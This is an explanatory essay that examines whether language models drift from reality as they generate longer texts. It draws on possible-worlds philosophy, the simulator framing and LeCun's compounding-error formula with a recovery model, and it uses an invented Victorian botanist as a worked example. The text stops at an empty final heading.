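# Whether language models drift from reality into fictional worlds as they write more text

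## How a language model writes, and what it means for a text to describe a world

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. When a model lacks a fact, it often makes up something plausible, which becomes part of the text that later pieces depend on. The drift thesis is the claim that models keep these inventions and build on them, so the world a text describes becomes less and less like ours as the text gets longer.

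### One token at a time

The small pieces of text that a model writes are called tokens. They can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. A model's context is all the text it takes as input when it computes the next token, including the user's words and whatever the model has written so far. The maximum length of the context is called the context window. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, gives it as 4,096 tokens for the older Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

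For every token in the vocabulary, the model computes a probability that this token comes next. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the probability of a whole text:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation is the chain rule of probability and holds for any sequence. Models differ in the numbers they compute for the factors on the right.

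To pick each token, the software can take the most probable one every time, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) explains that values below 1 favour the likely tokens, while values above 1 give the unlikely ones a better chance. The software then adds the token to the context, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. This loop, called autoregressive generation, repeats until a special token marks the end.

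*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example opening "Billy woke up in a". Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives "hotel" a probability of 20% as the next word and "spaceship" 1%. The model will sample "hotel" 20 times as often as "spaceship", and the story may then go on to a lobby and a lost key. But if it samples "spaceship", words like "airlock" go from very improbable to likely. The model conditions on "spaceship" as it does on every other earlier token. Nothing in the context marks the word as improbable, or as the model's own output rather than the user's typing, though the network may still be able to compute that it was improbable.

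Factual answers can fork in the same way. Bigelow and colleagues took answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and, at each token, generated many new continuations from the alternatives that the model rated as probable. For one question, the right answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the outcomes abruptly converged on a wrong answer, Mia Sara. This is one example, but the experimenters found abrupt changes in many of the answers they analysed.

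### Why a sampled token counts as given

*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that in training, a model predicts each token from the real text before it, whereas in use it predicts from tokens it has generated itself. People wrote most of the real text, and people who state the year of a botanist's first book have usually looked it up. The stated year is therefore decent evidence about the botanist, and a model that has learned to predict such text well will use it as evidence.

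Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, reduce the resulting mistake to a game with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement has probability ½. A model learns from the record of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model merely watches the expert open box 1, it should conclude that the prize is in box 1:

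P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = 1

Now the model has to play, without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box ½ and samples box 1. If it then applies the same equation to its own move, it predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it happened to draw. The correct probability is still ½, because a blind choice carries no information about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues write the correct calculation with the operator "do", which marks an action as the model's own intervention:

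P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

They call the mistake a self-delusion and illustrate it with a restaurant ordering system that announces cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again.

The mistake occurs only when the model lacks the relevant information. If it has already seen where the prize is, its choice of box adds nothing to what it knew, and the two calculations agree. On this account, a sampled token that repeats something the context already settles is likewise harmless, and the problem arises when the model samples a year it did not know. The account is a derivation about an ideal predictor, not a measurement of any chatbot, and Ortega and colleagues show that training with a suitable error signal can teach a system to treat its own actions as interventions. How far actual models behave like the player in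 the game is an empirical question.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a chatbot that plays twenty questions and has to "think of" an object. According to the paper, the chatbot does not choose one at the start, as a human player would, but generates each answer to fit the answers before it. If the user asks for the final reveal a second time, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The paper describes the possible continuations as a branching tree in which each branch is a distinct "world", and sampling as following one path through the tree. It adds that the chatbot could easily avoid the problem by writing the object down in a monologue that the user does not see, since the object would then be in the context and later answers would depend on it.

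### Base, chat and reasoning models

A base model has learned only to continue text. Shanahan and colleagues describe its function as predicting which tokens are likely to come next, if the text comes from the same source as the public text of the internet. A good base model can continue a novel from its first page or an encyclopedia entry from its first half, even if its training data didn't contain the facts needed to complete the entry.

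A chat model is a base model trained further to answer as an assistant. A reasoning model is trained further to write out its working, often at length, before it answers. The open model family that *Olmo 3* (2025) documents has all three. Its developers trained a base model, then an "Instruct" version for conversation and a "Think" version for explicit reasoning. They trained each version by fine-tuning on example answers, then tuning on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with their further-trained versions, notes that the Instruct and Think versions with 7 billion parameters start from the same base model.

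All three kinds of model generate text autoregressively. Further training changes the probabilities but not this process, so a reasoning model's working becomes part of its context just as a novel's first page does. But what counts as a good continuation depends on the kind of model. A base model that adds more inventions to an opening full of them is doing what it learned to do, while the same behaviour is a fault in an assistant asked for a biography. Evidence about one kind of model therefore does not automatically apply to the others.

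### The world of a text

Philosophers use "possible world" to mean a complete way things could be, down to the last detail. In this report, the world of a text is the set of possible worlds in which everything the text asserts is true. It is a set because no text specifies everything. For example, a biography of a botanist that never mentions her shoe size is compatible with worlds in which she wore a size four and others in which she wore a size six.

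In symbols, if a text T makes the assertions s₁ to sₙ, and W(s) is the set of possible worlds in which s is true, then

W(T) = W(s₁) ∩ W(s₂) ∩ … ∩ W(sₙ)

where ∩ keeps only the worlds that belong to both sets. The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan (1980), in *The principle of minimal departure*, counts a world as an alternative to the real one as soon as a single proposition is true in one and false in the other. By that standard one wrong date is enough to put a biography outside our world.

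*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to hallucination, the usual name for false or unsupported output. Under its definition, a model hallucinates when the world its output describes disagrees with a reference world on at least one claim. The person evaluating the output has to specify the reference world. Suppose a passage in the context places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is an error if the reference is the passage, but true if the reference is the real world. From here on, the reference is the real world unless another is named. The paper also describes hallucination as a defect in a model's internal picture of the world, but its formal definition tests only the claims in the output. The world of a text is likewise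 a property of the text, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it.

### A biography with four kinds of trouble

Suppose a Victorian botanist called Edith Marlow grew up in Bristol with two sisters and no brothers. She collected ferns in Madeira and worked on them until her death, and few papers about her survive. Someone asks a chat model for her life story and gets several pages.

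The statement on the opening page that she spent her childhood in Bath is false, but the model did not necessarily invent it. It may have reproduced a mistake from an old obituary in its training data.

On the second page, the model writes that Marlow kept a tame jackdaw called Hector. No obituary, letter or prompt mentions a jackdaw, so this is an invented detail, meaning a specific claim that the model produced without support from its training data, its context or any other source. The detail would still be invented even if it happened to be true.

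Then Marlow's brother Thomas pays for the voyage to Madeira, although according to the opening page Marlow has no brothers. The contradiction is within the text, so a reader who has never heard of Marlow can tell that at least one of the two statements is false, but not which one.

The last page is headed "An imagined meeting with Charles Darwin" and describes a conversation with him over tea. The user asked for this scene and the heading labels it as fiction, so it misleads nobody.

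One sentence can fall under several of these descriptions, as the sentence about Thomas does if the model made him up. The distinctions matter because people easily take "false" to mean "fictional". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out that a physics textbook with errors is not fiction, and that a historical novel would still be fiction if its made-up parts happened to match the facts. Philosophers disagree about what makes a text fiction. For John Searle, it is the author's intention to pretend to assert something without trying to deceive; for Kendall Walton, it is the text's function as a prop in a game of make-believe. Walton's criterion is easier to apply to a language model, since Shanahan and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to speak literally of a chatbot's intentions. This section therefore emphasizes whether the request or the text itself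 declares the text to be fiction.

The jackdaw has more in common with "Jimmy's World", the largely invented 1980 *Washington Post* article that won Janet Cooke a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned. Philosophers disagree over whether the article is fiction, but it was not presented as fiction, and neither are the inventions in a biography written by a model. Saying that a model "drifts into a fictional world" therefore uses "fictional" loosely, to describe a world that is not ours.

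Contradictions pose a problem for this definition. No possible world contains a Marlow who both has and lacks a brother, so the set W(T) is empty and, strictly speaking, the whole biography describes nothing. That seems too harsh. David Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discusses the same problem in the Sherlock Holmes stories, which put Dr Watson's single war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. He divides an inconsistent story into consistent fragments and asks what is true in each. On the version of this method he came to prefer, it is true in the stories that Watson's wound was in the shoulder, and true that it was in the leg, but not true that he had a wound in both. A long text from a language model can be treated the same way, so that each consistent part describes a world even where the whole text does not.

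### Consistent and false, yet close to home

A text is consistent if its later statements agree with its earlier ones, whether or not any of them is true. This means that the set W(T) has at least one member. The text is true throughout only if the real world is one of those members, which is a much stricter condition. For example, a text might say that Marlow grew up in Bath as an only child, never left England, gave up botany at thirty and spent her last years as a schoolteacher in York. All of these claims are false, but no two of them conflict, so a reader who checked the text only for consistency would find nothing wrong.

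Each new statement can remove worlds from the set a text describes but cannot add any, so once a false statement has excluded the real world, later sentences cannot bring it back unless the text withdraws that statement. Checking only whether the real world is in the set is too coarse a test for the drift thesis, because a forty-page biography with one wrong date fails it just as one that is false throughout does. The thesis also needs some notion of how far a described world is from ours.

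In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) considers the worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if it holds in those of them that differ least from our own world. In a second version, the comparison is with the world as the author's community believed it to be. Ryan's principle of minimal departure turns the same idea into a rule for readers. The handbook entry *Possible Worlds* illustrates it with a winged horse, which readers imagine as an ordinary horse in every respect except the wings.

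Most fiction therefore shares nearly all its facts with the real world. A novel changes some facts explicitly and others as a consequence, and the rest stay the same. Friend, in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, goes further than a rule of inference and argues that every real truth holds in a story unless the work excludes it. Swift never mentions Gulliver's internal organs, but it would be absurd to deny that he has them. She argues that stories would otherwise be incomprehensible. Even in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where mice commissioned the Earth, readers understand the characters, including the aliens, through ordinary human psychology. She also cites experiments in which people read about a man who steals from a shop till and later learns that his friend has lost his job over the missing money. Although the story named no emotion, they read a following sentence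 faster when it mentioned the man's guilt than when it mentioned his pride.

One complication is that fantasy dragons breathe fire by convention, even though a dragon that did not would be closer to reality. Another comes from the literary theorist Lubomír Doležel, who holds that fictional worlds have real gaps, so there is no fact about how many children Lady Macbeth had. *Possible Worlds* replies that readers do not picture Goethe's characters as bodiless minds merely because the novel does not mention their bodies. Friend's view also has the odd consequence, which she accepts, that a story contains countless facts that neither its author nor its readers could ever consider.

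Paradigm cases still overlap heavily with the real world, and the false life of Edith Marlow overlaps just as much. Its Bath is the real Bath, its England has the real coastline, and its schoolteacher needs food and sleep. But Lewis's notion of closeness has no unit. Someone who counts false claims will count the jackdaw and an invented war as one departure each, although the war would change thousands of other facts and the jackdaw hardly any.

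## The argument for drift, premise by premise

### Who has made the argument

*Snippets on Living In Reality*, a loose collection of notes on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, states the drift thesis most plainly. It compares the output of language models to the Harry Potter books, whose world has mostly the same cities as ours because it is easier to make up fewer details. According to the post, the worlds that language models write about also match ours by default, but a model that makes up a detail and then keeps its text consistent with it "has begun to paint a fictional world".

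The post then compares virtual reality with augmented reality. The programmer of a virtual world can change anything in it by changing the code. Augmented reality has to fit its images onto a real room that the programmer did not choose, and the post suggests that this is why it works so much less well. The post says language models may be impressive in the same way as virtual reality. When they make something up, there is "no tight feedback loop" to correct them, so their text moves further from reality with every token. The post introduces this idea with a "maybe" and offers no experiment to support it.

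Coherence matters to the argument because, according to the post, it distinguishes a fictional world from a topic about which people say conflicting things. A model that made random, unrelated mistakes would write false text, but the mistakes would not together describe another world.

*Fictional Thinking and Real Thinking*, by the forum user johnswentworth (2025), develops the idea that reality corrects people and fiction does not. He suggests asking which world a set of symbols describes. The numbers in a spreadsheet of crop yields describe the physical world, which can "push back". Nobody can measure the temperature of Harry Potter's room under the stairs, so a made-up figure for it can be wrong only if it contradicts something else in the books. The post is about human thinking and builds on *Fake thinking and real thinking* (Carlsmith, 2025), which distinguishes thought that engages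 with reality from thought that stays among abstract maps and models. But one of the post's examples comes close to the drift thesis. In that example, people who defend a fixed position instead of updating it are talking about the world in which that position is true, whether or not that world is ours.

A footnote to the same post raises a problem with the word "fictional". Children who stop playing at burglars because they heard a footstep are thinking about the real world, and if there is no burglar, they are wrong about it. By that standard, a biography that gets Edith Marlow's birthplace wrong is still about the real Marlow, whereas *Snippets* would count it as the beginning of a fiction. The drift thesis does not depend on the answer, since a text about a real person can still describe a world far from ours.

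### Language models as simulators

The idea that a model generates worlds predates these posts. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compares GPT, OpenAI's family of models, to the laws of physics. Physical laws determine what can follow from any state of the world, and GPT gives probabilities for what comes next in any text. The characters and events in the text are "simulacra", which follow the model's rules but are distinct from it, as a planet is distinct from the law of gravity. Janus wanted people to stop treating GPT as an agent with its own goals or as an oracle that tries to give true answers.

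A few pages of text leave most of a situation unspecified. On Conjecture's account, the model fills in further details only as the text needs them, much as a video game may draw a room only when the player opens the door. Until then, there may be no fact about what those details are. Suppose a detective story says that the housekeeper claims to have been asleep, but not whether she is lying. If a user generates the ending several times, she may turn out to be honest in one version and the murderer in another. In a real investigation, she either did it or did not before anybody asked. Each version reads like a discovery, and only someone who compares them will notice that the model made up the answer as it wrote. The twenty-questions chatbot that Shanahan and colleagues describe likewise does not settle on its hidden object until it has to name it.

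Factual answers also vary from one request to the next. Three requests for Marlow's biography might produce three different birthplaces, Whitby, Penzance and Norwich, but the same account of her collecting ferns in Madeira. Disagreement between versions is a rough sign that the model is guessing. Agreement is weaker evidence of truth, because a mistake in an old obituary could appear in every version.

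However, the simulator view does not straightforwardly support the drift thesis. Conjecture's essay argues that as a model gets better at prediction, the long texts it generates become harder to distinguish statistically from the texts in its training data. If human biographies are about as reliable on the last page as on the first, a perfect imitation should not become visibly less reliable either. But the imitation resembles other texts, not necessarily reality, so a flawless imitation of a botanist's biography may describe a botanist who never lived. The essay also points out that a simulation with the wrong laws will diverge systematically from reality. A model that had learned something false about Victorian shipping could therefore make errors about one voyage after another without building on anything it had made up earlier.

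Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, argues that this applies to ChatGPT as well as to base models. He describes ChatGPT as a simulator trained to play one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. If he is right, what the model writes when a fact is missing depends partly on the character it is playing. A novelist would make up a birthplace, while an honest assistant ought to write that the records do not give one.

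### Barnes's criticism

In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes doubts that the simulator view adds much to the plainer description that a model predicts which token would come next in its training data, given the tokens so far. She thinks it is more useful to ask what is in the training data than to imagine an accurate simulation of the world. Suppose a user describes a very expensive experiment that nobody has run and lets the model write up the results. The model might predict what people would have written if they had put a made-up version into the training data, which need not depend on what the experiment would actually show.

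Barnes also describes a kind of error in which a model writes as if its context contained text that is not there. In her example, the prompt introduces a blog post but includes only its title, "The Future Of NLP", followed by a question about what the post says about the history of the field. The model replies that the post mentions rapid progress over the past few decades. She suspects that such errors arise partly because training documents often have pieces missing, such as text inside an image. She disagrees with an argument she had heard that training could never teach a model to tell this situation from one where the text is present, since the model simulates a person reading a page in both cases. Copying a quotation from the context and making one up are quite different computations, so she would be surprised if there were no way to tell which one the model is performing. If she is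 right, the way language models work does not force them to treat something they invented exactly like a fact they were given.

Her expectation about long texts is similar to the drift thesis but not the same. She expects that as models keep generating, their errors and limitations will accumulate and the text will leave the training distribution fairly quickly, so that it no longer looks like the text they were trained to predict. It is then unclear what a correct continuation would be, because the training data contain nothing comparable. A later model might also identify its context as language model output and start to imitate the older models whose output it was trained on.

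Janus, by contrast, reports using GPT-3 to write texts that kept their continuity for up to hundreds of pages. A commenter on Barnes's post suggests that the conflict is smaller than it seems, because Janus's long runs involved a fair amount of human pruning and editing. The same commenter recalls story threads that GPT resolved much later in unexpected ways, as if it had planned them from the start. These are anecdotes about models from 2022 or earlier, and they provide little evidence about unaided generation.

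The drift thesis predicts text that stays coherent while becoming less true, which a fact-checker would notice but an ordinary reader might not. If Barnes is right, the text would become strange enough for an ordinary reader to notice. Both problems could occur in the same text. Barnes's argument applies most directly to models trained only to predict text that others wrote. Reinforcement learning scores a model on answers it has generated, so its own output is no longer unlike the text it was trained on. But this training corrects drift only if the scoring penalises false claims.

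### The premises

As an argument, the drift thesis runs as follows:

1. A text that a model writes about a real subject starts close to reality.
2. To continue it, the model has to supply details that it does not know.
3. The model treats the details it has supplied as settled.
4. Later text builds on them.
5. Nothing outside the text corrects them.
6. Therefore the world of the text gets further from ours as the text gets longer.

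*Snippets* states most of this outright and takes for granted that a model will often lack the details it needs.

Suppose Edith Marlow was born and grew up in Bristol, and a model without this information starts writing her biography. The opening paragraph correctly describes her as a Victorian botanist who collected ferns in Madeira. Biographies usually give a birthplace, so the model samples one and gets Whitby. "Whitby" is now part of the context, just as "ferns" and "Madeira" are.

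On the next page, Marlow attends a small school for the daughters of Whitby sea captains. She grows up speaking Yorkshire dialect, and a London editor cuts the dialect words from her first article. Childhood walks on the beach get her interested in seaweed, and she later moves on to ferns. A shipowner who knew her father finds her a berth to Madeira. She really did make that voyage, but this explanation of it is false. Each step is plausible for somebody from Whitby. The user has no other source and so doesn't object, and a reader looking for contradictions would not find any.

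If the model had invented a jackdaw instead, it could have mentioned the bird once and never returned to it. The rest of the biography would be consistent with the bird but would not depend on it. A model can therefore stay consistent with an invention without building on it. The drift thesis requires that the model build on its inventions, because otherwise a long text only accumulates isolated mistakes.

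The argument can fail at several points. The model could have written that Marlow's birthplace is unknown. But *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) found that more advanced models respond to uncertainty less by repeating themselves or producing garbled text and more by hallucinating, which is some reason to doubt that it would. The model could also write "Whitby" and later withdraw it. The two-box game of Ortega and colleagues gives a reason to expect that it won't, at least if it treats its own guess as evidence.

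The model could instead lose track of Whitby and write, ten pages later, that Marlow went to school in Bristol. That contradiction would bring the text back towards the truth. A model that often loses track of its inventions will therefore drift less than one that keeps track of them all. The commenter Dagon, replying to johnswentworth, prefers the word "scenario" to "world" because "world" implies a large-scale consistency that much fiction lacks. Long model texts may lack it too, and the argument fails to the extent that they do.

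Whether the premise about outside correction holds depends on the setting in which the model works. It holds for a model that writes a biography in one go with no tools, but not if the model can search an archive or if Marlow's great-niece reads each page as it appears. Other systems could have the problem too. A reader of *Snippets* imagines a version of Google Maps that updates very slowly and adds inferences to its observations without quickly checking them. That map would also gradually come to describe a fictional place.

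*Snippets* itself supports a further objection. If the worlds of these texts match ours by default, they should still match on page forty. Whitby changes Marlow's school and her accent, but not the date of Queen Victoria's death or the climate of Madeira, and the model can keep getting those right. So what the model learned in training gives it some tendency to stay close to reality, even without outside correction. How far a text drifts depends on how much of it the inventions affect.

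### Whether the text was ever close to reality

Some critics would reject the first step of the argument. A language model learns from text, so it can learn how the words "true", "false" and "dream" relate to other words, but it cannot compare any of them with the world. On this view, a language model normally makes things up, and its text cannot drift away from reality because it was never in contact with it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2023), calls language models "dream machines" and writes that hallucination is, in a sense, all they do. He says that the prompt starts the dream, and that people call it a hallucination only when it is factually wrong.

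But Karpathy also says that the dream usually ends up somewhere useful. That makes sense, because much of the text the model learns from was shaped by the real world. Many of the people who wrote about Bristol had seen it, and others had read accounts by people who had. They put Bristol on the River Avon because it is there, and a model that predicts their texts well will put it there too. Gordon Seidoh Worley makes a similar point in a comment on johnswentworth's post. He suspects that language models are "all fiction" and do not separate fiction from reality as people do, but he thinks their training data are so rich that their output matches reality anyway. This is enough for the opening premise, which is about whether the model's claims are true, not how it arrived at them.

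However, the correlation between text and world varies by subject. It is strong for Bristol, which thousands of people have described, and weak for Marlow, about whom hardly anyone has written. It also depends on the prompt, because the training data include novels, and a model given what reads like the start of a novel will tend to continue it as one. For an obscure subject, the premise may hold for a paragraph at most. Obscure subjects are a poor test of drift, because if nearly everything specific is false by the second paragraph, the text has little room to get worse. A subject that the model knows moderately well would be a better test.

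The objection does support the premise about outside correction. The model's contact with the world was second-hand and ended with its training. A human biographer who doubts that Marlow was born in Whitby can check the parish register, while a model without tools can only reread its own text and consult what it has learned. One commenter on *Snippets* argues that staying in touch with reality takes constant work, and that anyone who stops falls back on a "dream mashup" of stored ideas. A reasoning model can do some of this work by checking a draft against other things it knows, but that will not help if none of them bears on Marlow's birthplace.

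### Four quantities

"Further from reality" could mean several things, and some of them are true of any long text. Suppose a text makes n claims, and claim i has probability fᵢ of being false. Four quantities are worth separating:

- The **number of false claims** has the expected value f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ.
- The **chance that the whole text is true** is the probability that none of the n claims is false.
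- The **false share at a position** is fᵢ, which an experimenter can estimate by checking the claims at the same position in many texts.
- The **dependent share** is the share of claims at a position that the model would not have made without an earlier invention.

If a careful human author gets 2% of claims wrong throughout a text, and each error is independent of the others, then a text of n claims has an expected 0.02 × n false claims. The chance that the whole text is true is 0.98ⁿ.

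| Claims in the text | Expected false claims | Chance that the whole text is true | False share at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| 50 | 1 | 36% | 2% |
| 200 | 4 | 1.8% | 2% |

A 200-claim text almost certainly contains an error, even though its author has not drifted at all. Whether or not the errors are independent, adding a claim can never make it more likely that every claim is true. Yann LeCun's formula for compounding errors has the same form as 0.98ⁿ. *Snippets* describes a text as becoming "more and more fictional", which is trivially true if it means the number of false claims. The thesis has real content only if it is about the false share or the dependent share.

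An average over the whole text can hide a change in the share of false claims. If 2% of the first hundred claims are false and 10% of the next hundred are, 94% of all the claims are still true, even though false claims are five times as common in the second half.

One might assume that the false share must rise whenever the dependent share does, but this is not so. Suppose the model considers twenty towns equally likely as Marlow's birthplace, one of them Bristol. Whichever town it writes, it then gives an 80% chance that she went to school there and divides the other 20% equally among the remaining nineteen. The school therefore depends heavily on the birthplace. The chance that the model correctly puts the school in Bristol is

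0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × (0.20 / 19) = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05

This is the same 5% it would have achieved by guessing the school without mentioning a birthplace, but the errors now come in clusters. The model gets both facts right in 4% of biographies, compared with 0.25% if the two guesses were independent, and gets both wrong in most of the others. Building on a guess does not make the next guess worse on average if the model had no better information to use.

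An invention does make things worse if it displaces something the model would otherwise have got right. For example, the training data might include a list of pupils at a Bristol school with Marlow's name on it, and the model might name that school when asked directly, but name a school in Whitby once "Whitby" is in the context. An invention can also change the subject. A page about Marlow's Yorkshire dialect is almost entirely false claims about her, and without Whitby the model might have written that page about ferns, where it could have got some facts right.

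The false share can also rise for reasons unrelated to earlier inventions. Biographies tend to begin with the facts that are easiest to know, such as a person's name, profession and main achievement, and leave obscure matters for later. An experimenter who finds more errors near the end should therefore ask for the later facts separately, or in a different order, to see whether they are just harder. To measure the dependent share, the experimenter can replace "Whitby" with "Bristol", generate the rest again many times, and see which claims change. Some of the claims that disappear will be true, such as that Whitby has a ruined abbey, so a high dependent share doesn't establish drift either. If the thesis is right, the false share should rise as the text goes on, and rise less when someone removes the earlier inventions.

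## Whether errors must compound with every token

If a model has even a small chance of going wrong at each token, a long enough text seems bound to go wrong. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put this argument into a formula and concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed". If he is right, length alone is enough to make a text drift from the truth, whether or not the model builds on its earlier inventions.

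### LeCun's formula

Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers. Suppose also that this happens independently at each token, and that an answer that has left the set never returns. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun presented this formula at a New York University seminar in September 2025. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, he mentioned the assumption of independence on his slide and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

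| Tokens in the answer | Chance of a correct answer at e = 1% | Chance of a correct answer at e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 3,000 | practically 0 | 5% |

A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words, so at an error rate of 1% per token, a model would almost never finish a two-page answer without an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the same result as a half-life. If e is the error rate per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every (ln 2)/e tokens, or about 70 tokens at 1% and 700 at 0.1%.

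People have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Pessimists say that even halving the error rate, a great achievement, only doubles the length of a reliable answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), however, point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

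The formula gives the chance that a text leaves the set of correct answers, but it doesn't describe what the text becomes afterward. The text might turn into gibberish, stay fluent but contradict itself, or become a fully consistent but false biography in which Edith Marlow grew up in Whitby. The drift thesis predicts only the last of these. The formula also covers only the chance that the whole text is true, which falls with length even without drift.

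LeCun still rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence, but his case does not rest on the formula alone. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he described language models as essentially a dead end and argued for systems that predict how an action will change the world. According to the summary of a May 2026 podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he objects that the models can't predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or model the messy physical world. Those objections could be correct even if errors did not compound, so they don't support the formula.

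### Unequal tokens and clustered errors

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from them. The algebra is sound if all three hold.

The first is plainly wrong for ordinary prose. In "Edith Marlow was born in Whitby and moved to London in 1861", a competent model will hardly ever get "was" or "and" wrong. The risk is in the towns and the year. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore use two error rates. If k of the n tokens are "key" tokens with error rate a, and the rest have a much lower rate b, then

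P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In one measurement, about 9% of tokens were key tokens. If a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% risk of error, and the other tokens have almost no risk, the text has a 40% chance of being correct. If every token carried a 1% risk, the chance would be 0.004%.

Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that k grows more slowly than n, and that for some tasks it stops growing, after which more text does not reduce reliability. That may be true of a proof that depends on a few decisions, but it is doubtful for a biography, in which every page brings new names and dates. If k stays at 9% of n, the decay is slower but still exponential. The 9% measures how many tokens depend on distant context, which is not quite the right quantity. A guess at Marlow's birthplace in the opening sentence depends on almost no context but can still be wrong. Arbuzov and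 colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings, and they have not fitted it to data.

The assumption that errors are independent also fails, with a less obvious effect. If 100 biographies make 100 claims each and 1% of all the claims are false, independent errors would leave about 37 biographies with no false claims. If one biography were entirely false and the others entirely true, the average error rate would still be 1%, but 99 biographies would have no false claims. When errors cluster, as they do if a model builds on its inventions, a formula that applies the average rate independently to each claim underestimates the number of flawless texts.

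*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gets this point wrong. It applies the formula to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so at an error rate of 5% per move, the chance of a flawless solution is about 20% for five discs (31 moves) and 0.15% for seven (127 moves). The paper treats such figures as upper limits because an error that makes the next step harder can only reduce the success rate. But an attempt at a flawless solution has already failed by the time an error can affect the next step. The chance of success therefore depends only on how likely an error is at each move when all the earlier moves were correct.

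### Adding recovery

The third assumption matters most to the drift thesis, and some recent theory still includes it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a reference text and assumes that extending both texts never reduces this distance, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. This is a reasonable way to count mistakes, because a false sentence stays false, but it does not settle whether the next sentence will also be false.

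Miranda suggests a chain with two states as the alternative. At each step, which for a biography is best thought of as a statement and not a token, the text is either on track or off track. From on track it goes off with probability e, and from off track it returns with probability r. If xₙ is the chance of being off track after n steps, then

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − r) xₙ + e (1 − xₙ)

The first term covers texts that were off track and stayed there, and the second covers texts that have just gone off. For a text that starts on track, the solution is

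xₙ = e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ]

The expression in square brackets rises from 0 towards 1 as n grows, so the formula's value never exceeds e/(e + r). When r = 0, that limit is 100% and the formula reduces to LeCun's, 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The table uses e = 0.01 throughout.

| Recovery probability r | Off track after 30 steps | Off track after 300 steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 95% | 100% |
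| 0.001 | 26% | 88% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.09 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose two language models are equally likely to go wrong after a true statement. One that returns to the truth after eleven statements on average (r = 0.09) is off track at most a tenth of the time, however long it writes, whereas one that never returns (r = 0) is almost certain to be off track after 300 statements. The drift thesis amounts to the claim that r is close to zero. Over the first thirty statements, r = 0 and r = 0.01 give similar results, so an experiment on short answers would tell us little about which is right.

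A model that recovers still leaves its earlier errors in the text. If "off track" means that the current statement is false, the model with r = 0.09 writes an average of about 29 false statements in 300, compared with about 206 without recovery. The chance that all 300 are true is 5% in both cases, as in LeCun's formula. A reader who needs every claim to be right has reason to worry about both texts, but only the one without recovery drifts further from reality as it goes on.

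The chain also understates the risk of drift because it treats a text that has returned to the truth like one that never left it. Suppose the biography moves on from Marlow's Whitby childhood to a correct account of her ferns. "Whitby" is still in the context, and when the text comes to her old age, the model may well write that she went home to Yorkshire. Earlier errors would then raise e. If they raised it from 0.01 to 0.03 while r stayed at 0.09, the ceiling would rise from 10% to 25%.

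Miranda focuses mainly on systems with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each step, such as the checker for Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can test. When the verifier rejects a step, the model can go back and try another, which gives it a substantial r. Miranda proposes fitting both models to success rates at different lengths but reports no results. Even a good result for proofs would not apply directly to factual writing, because no comparable program can reject a false birthplace for an obscure botanist.

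### The LessWrong exchange

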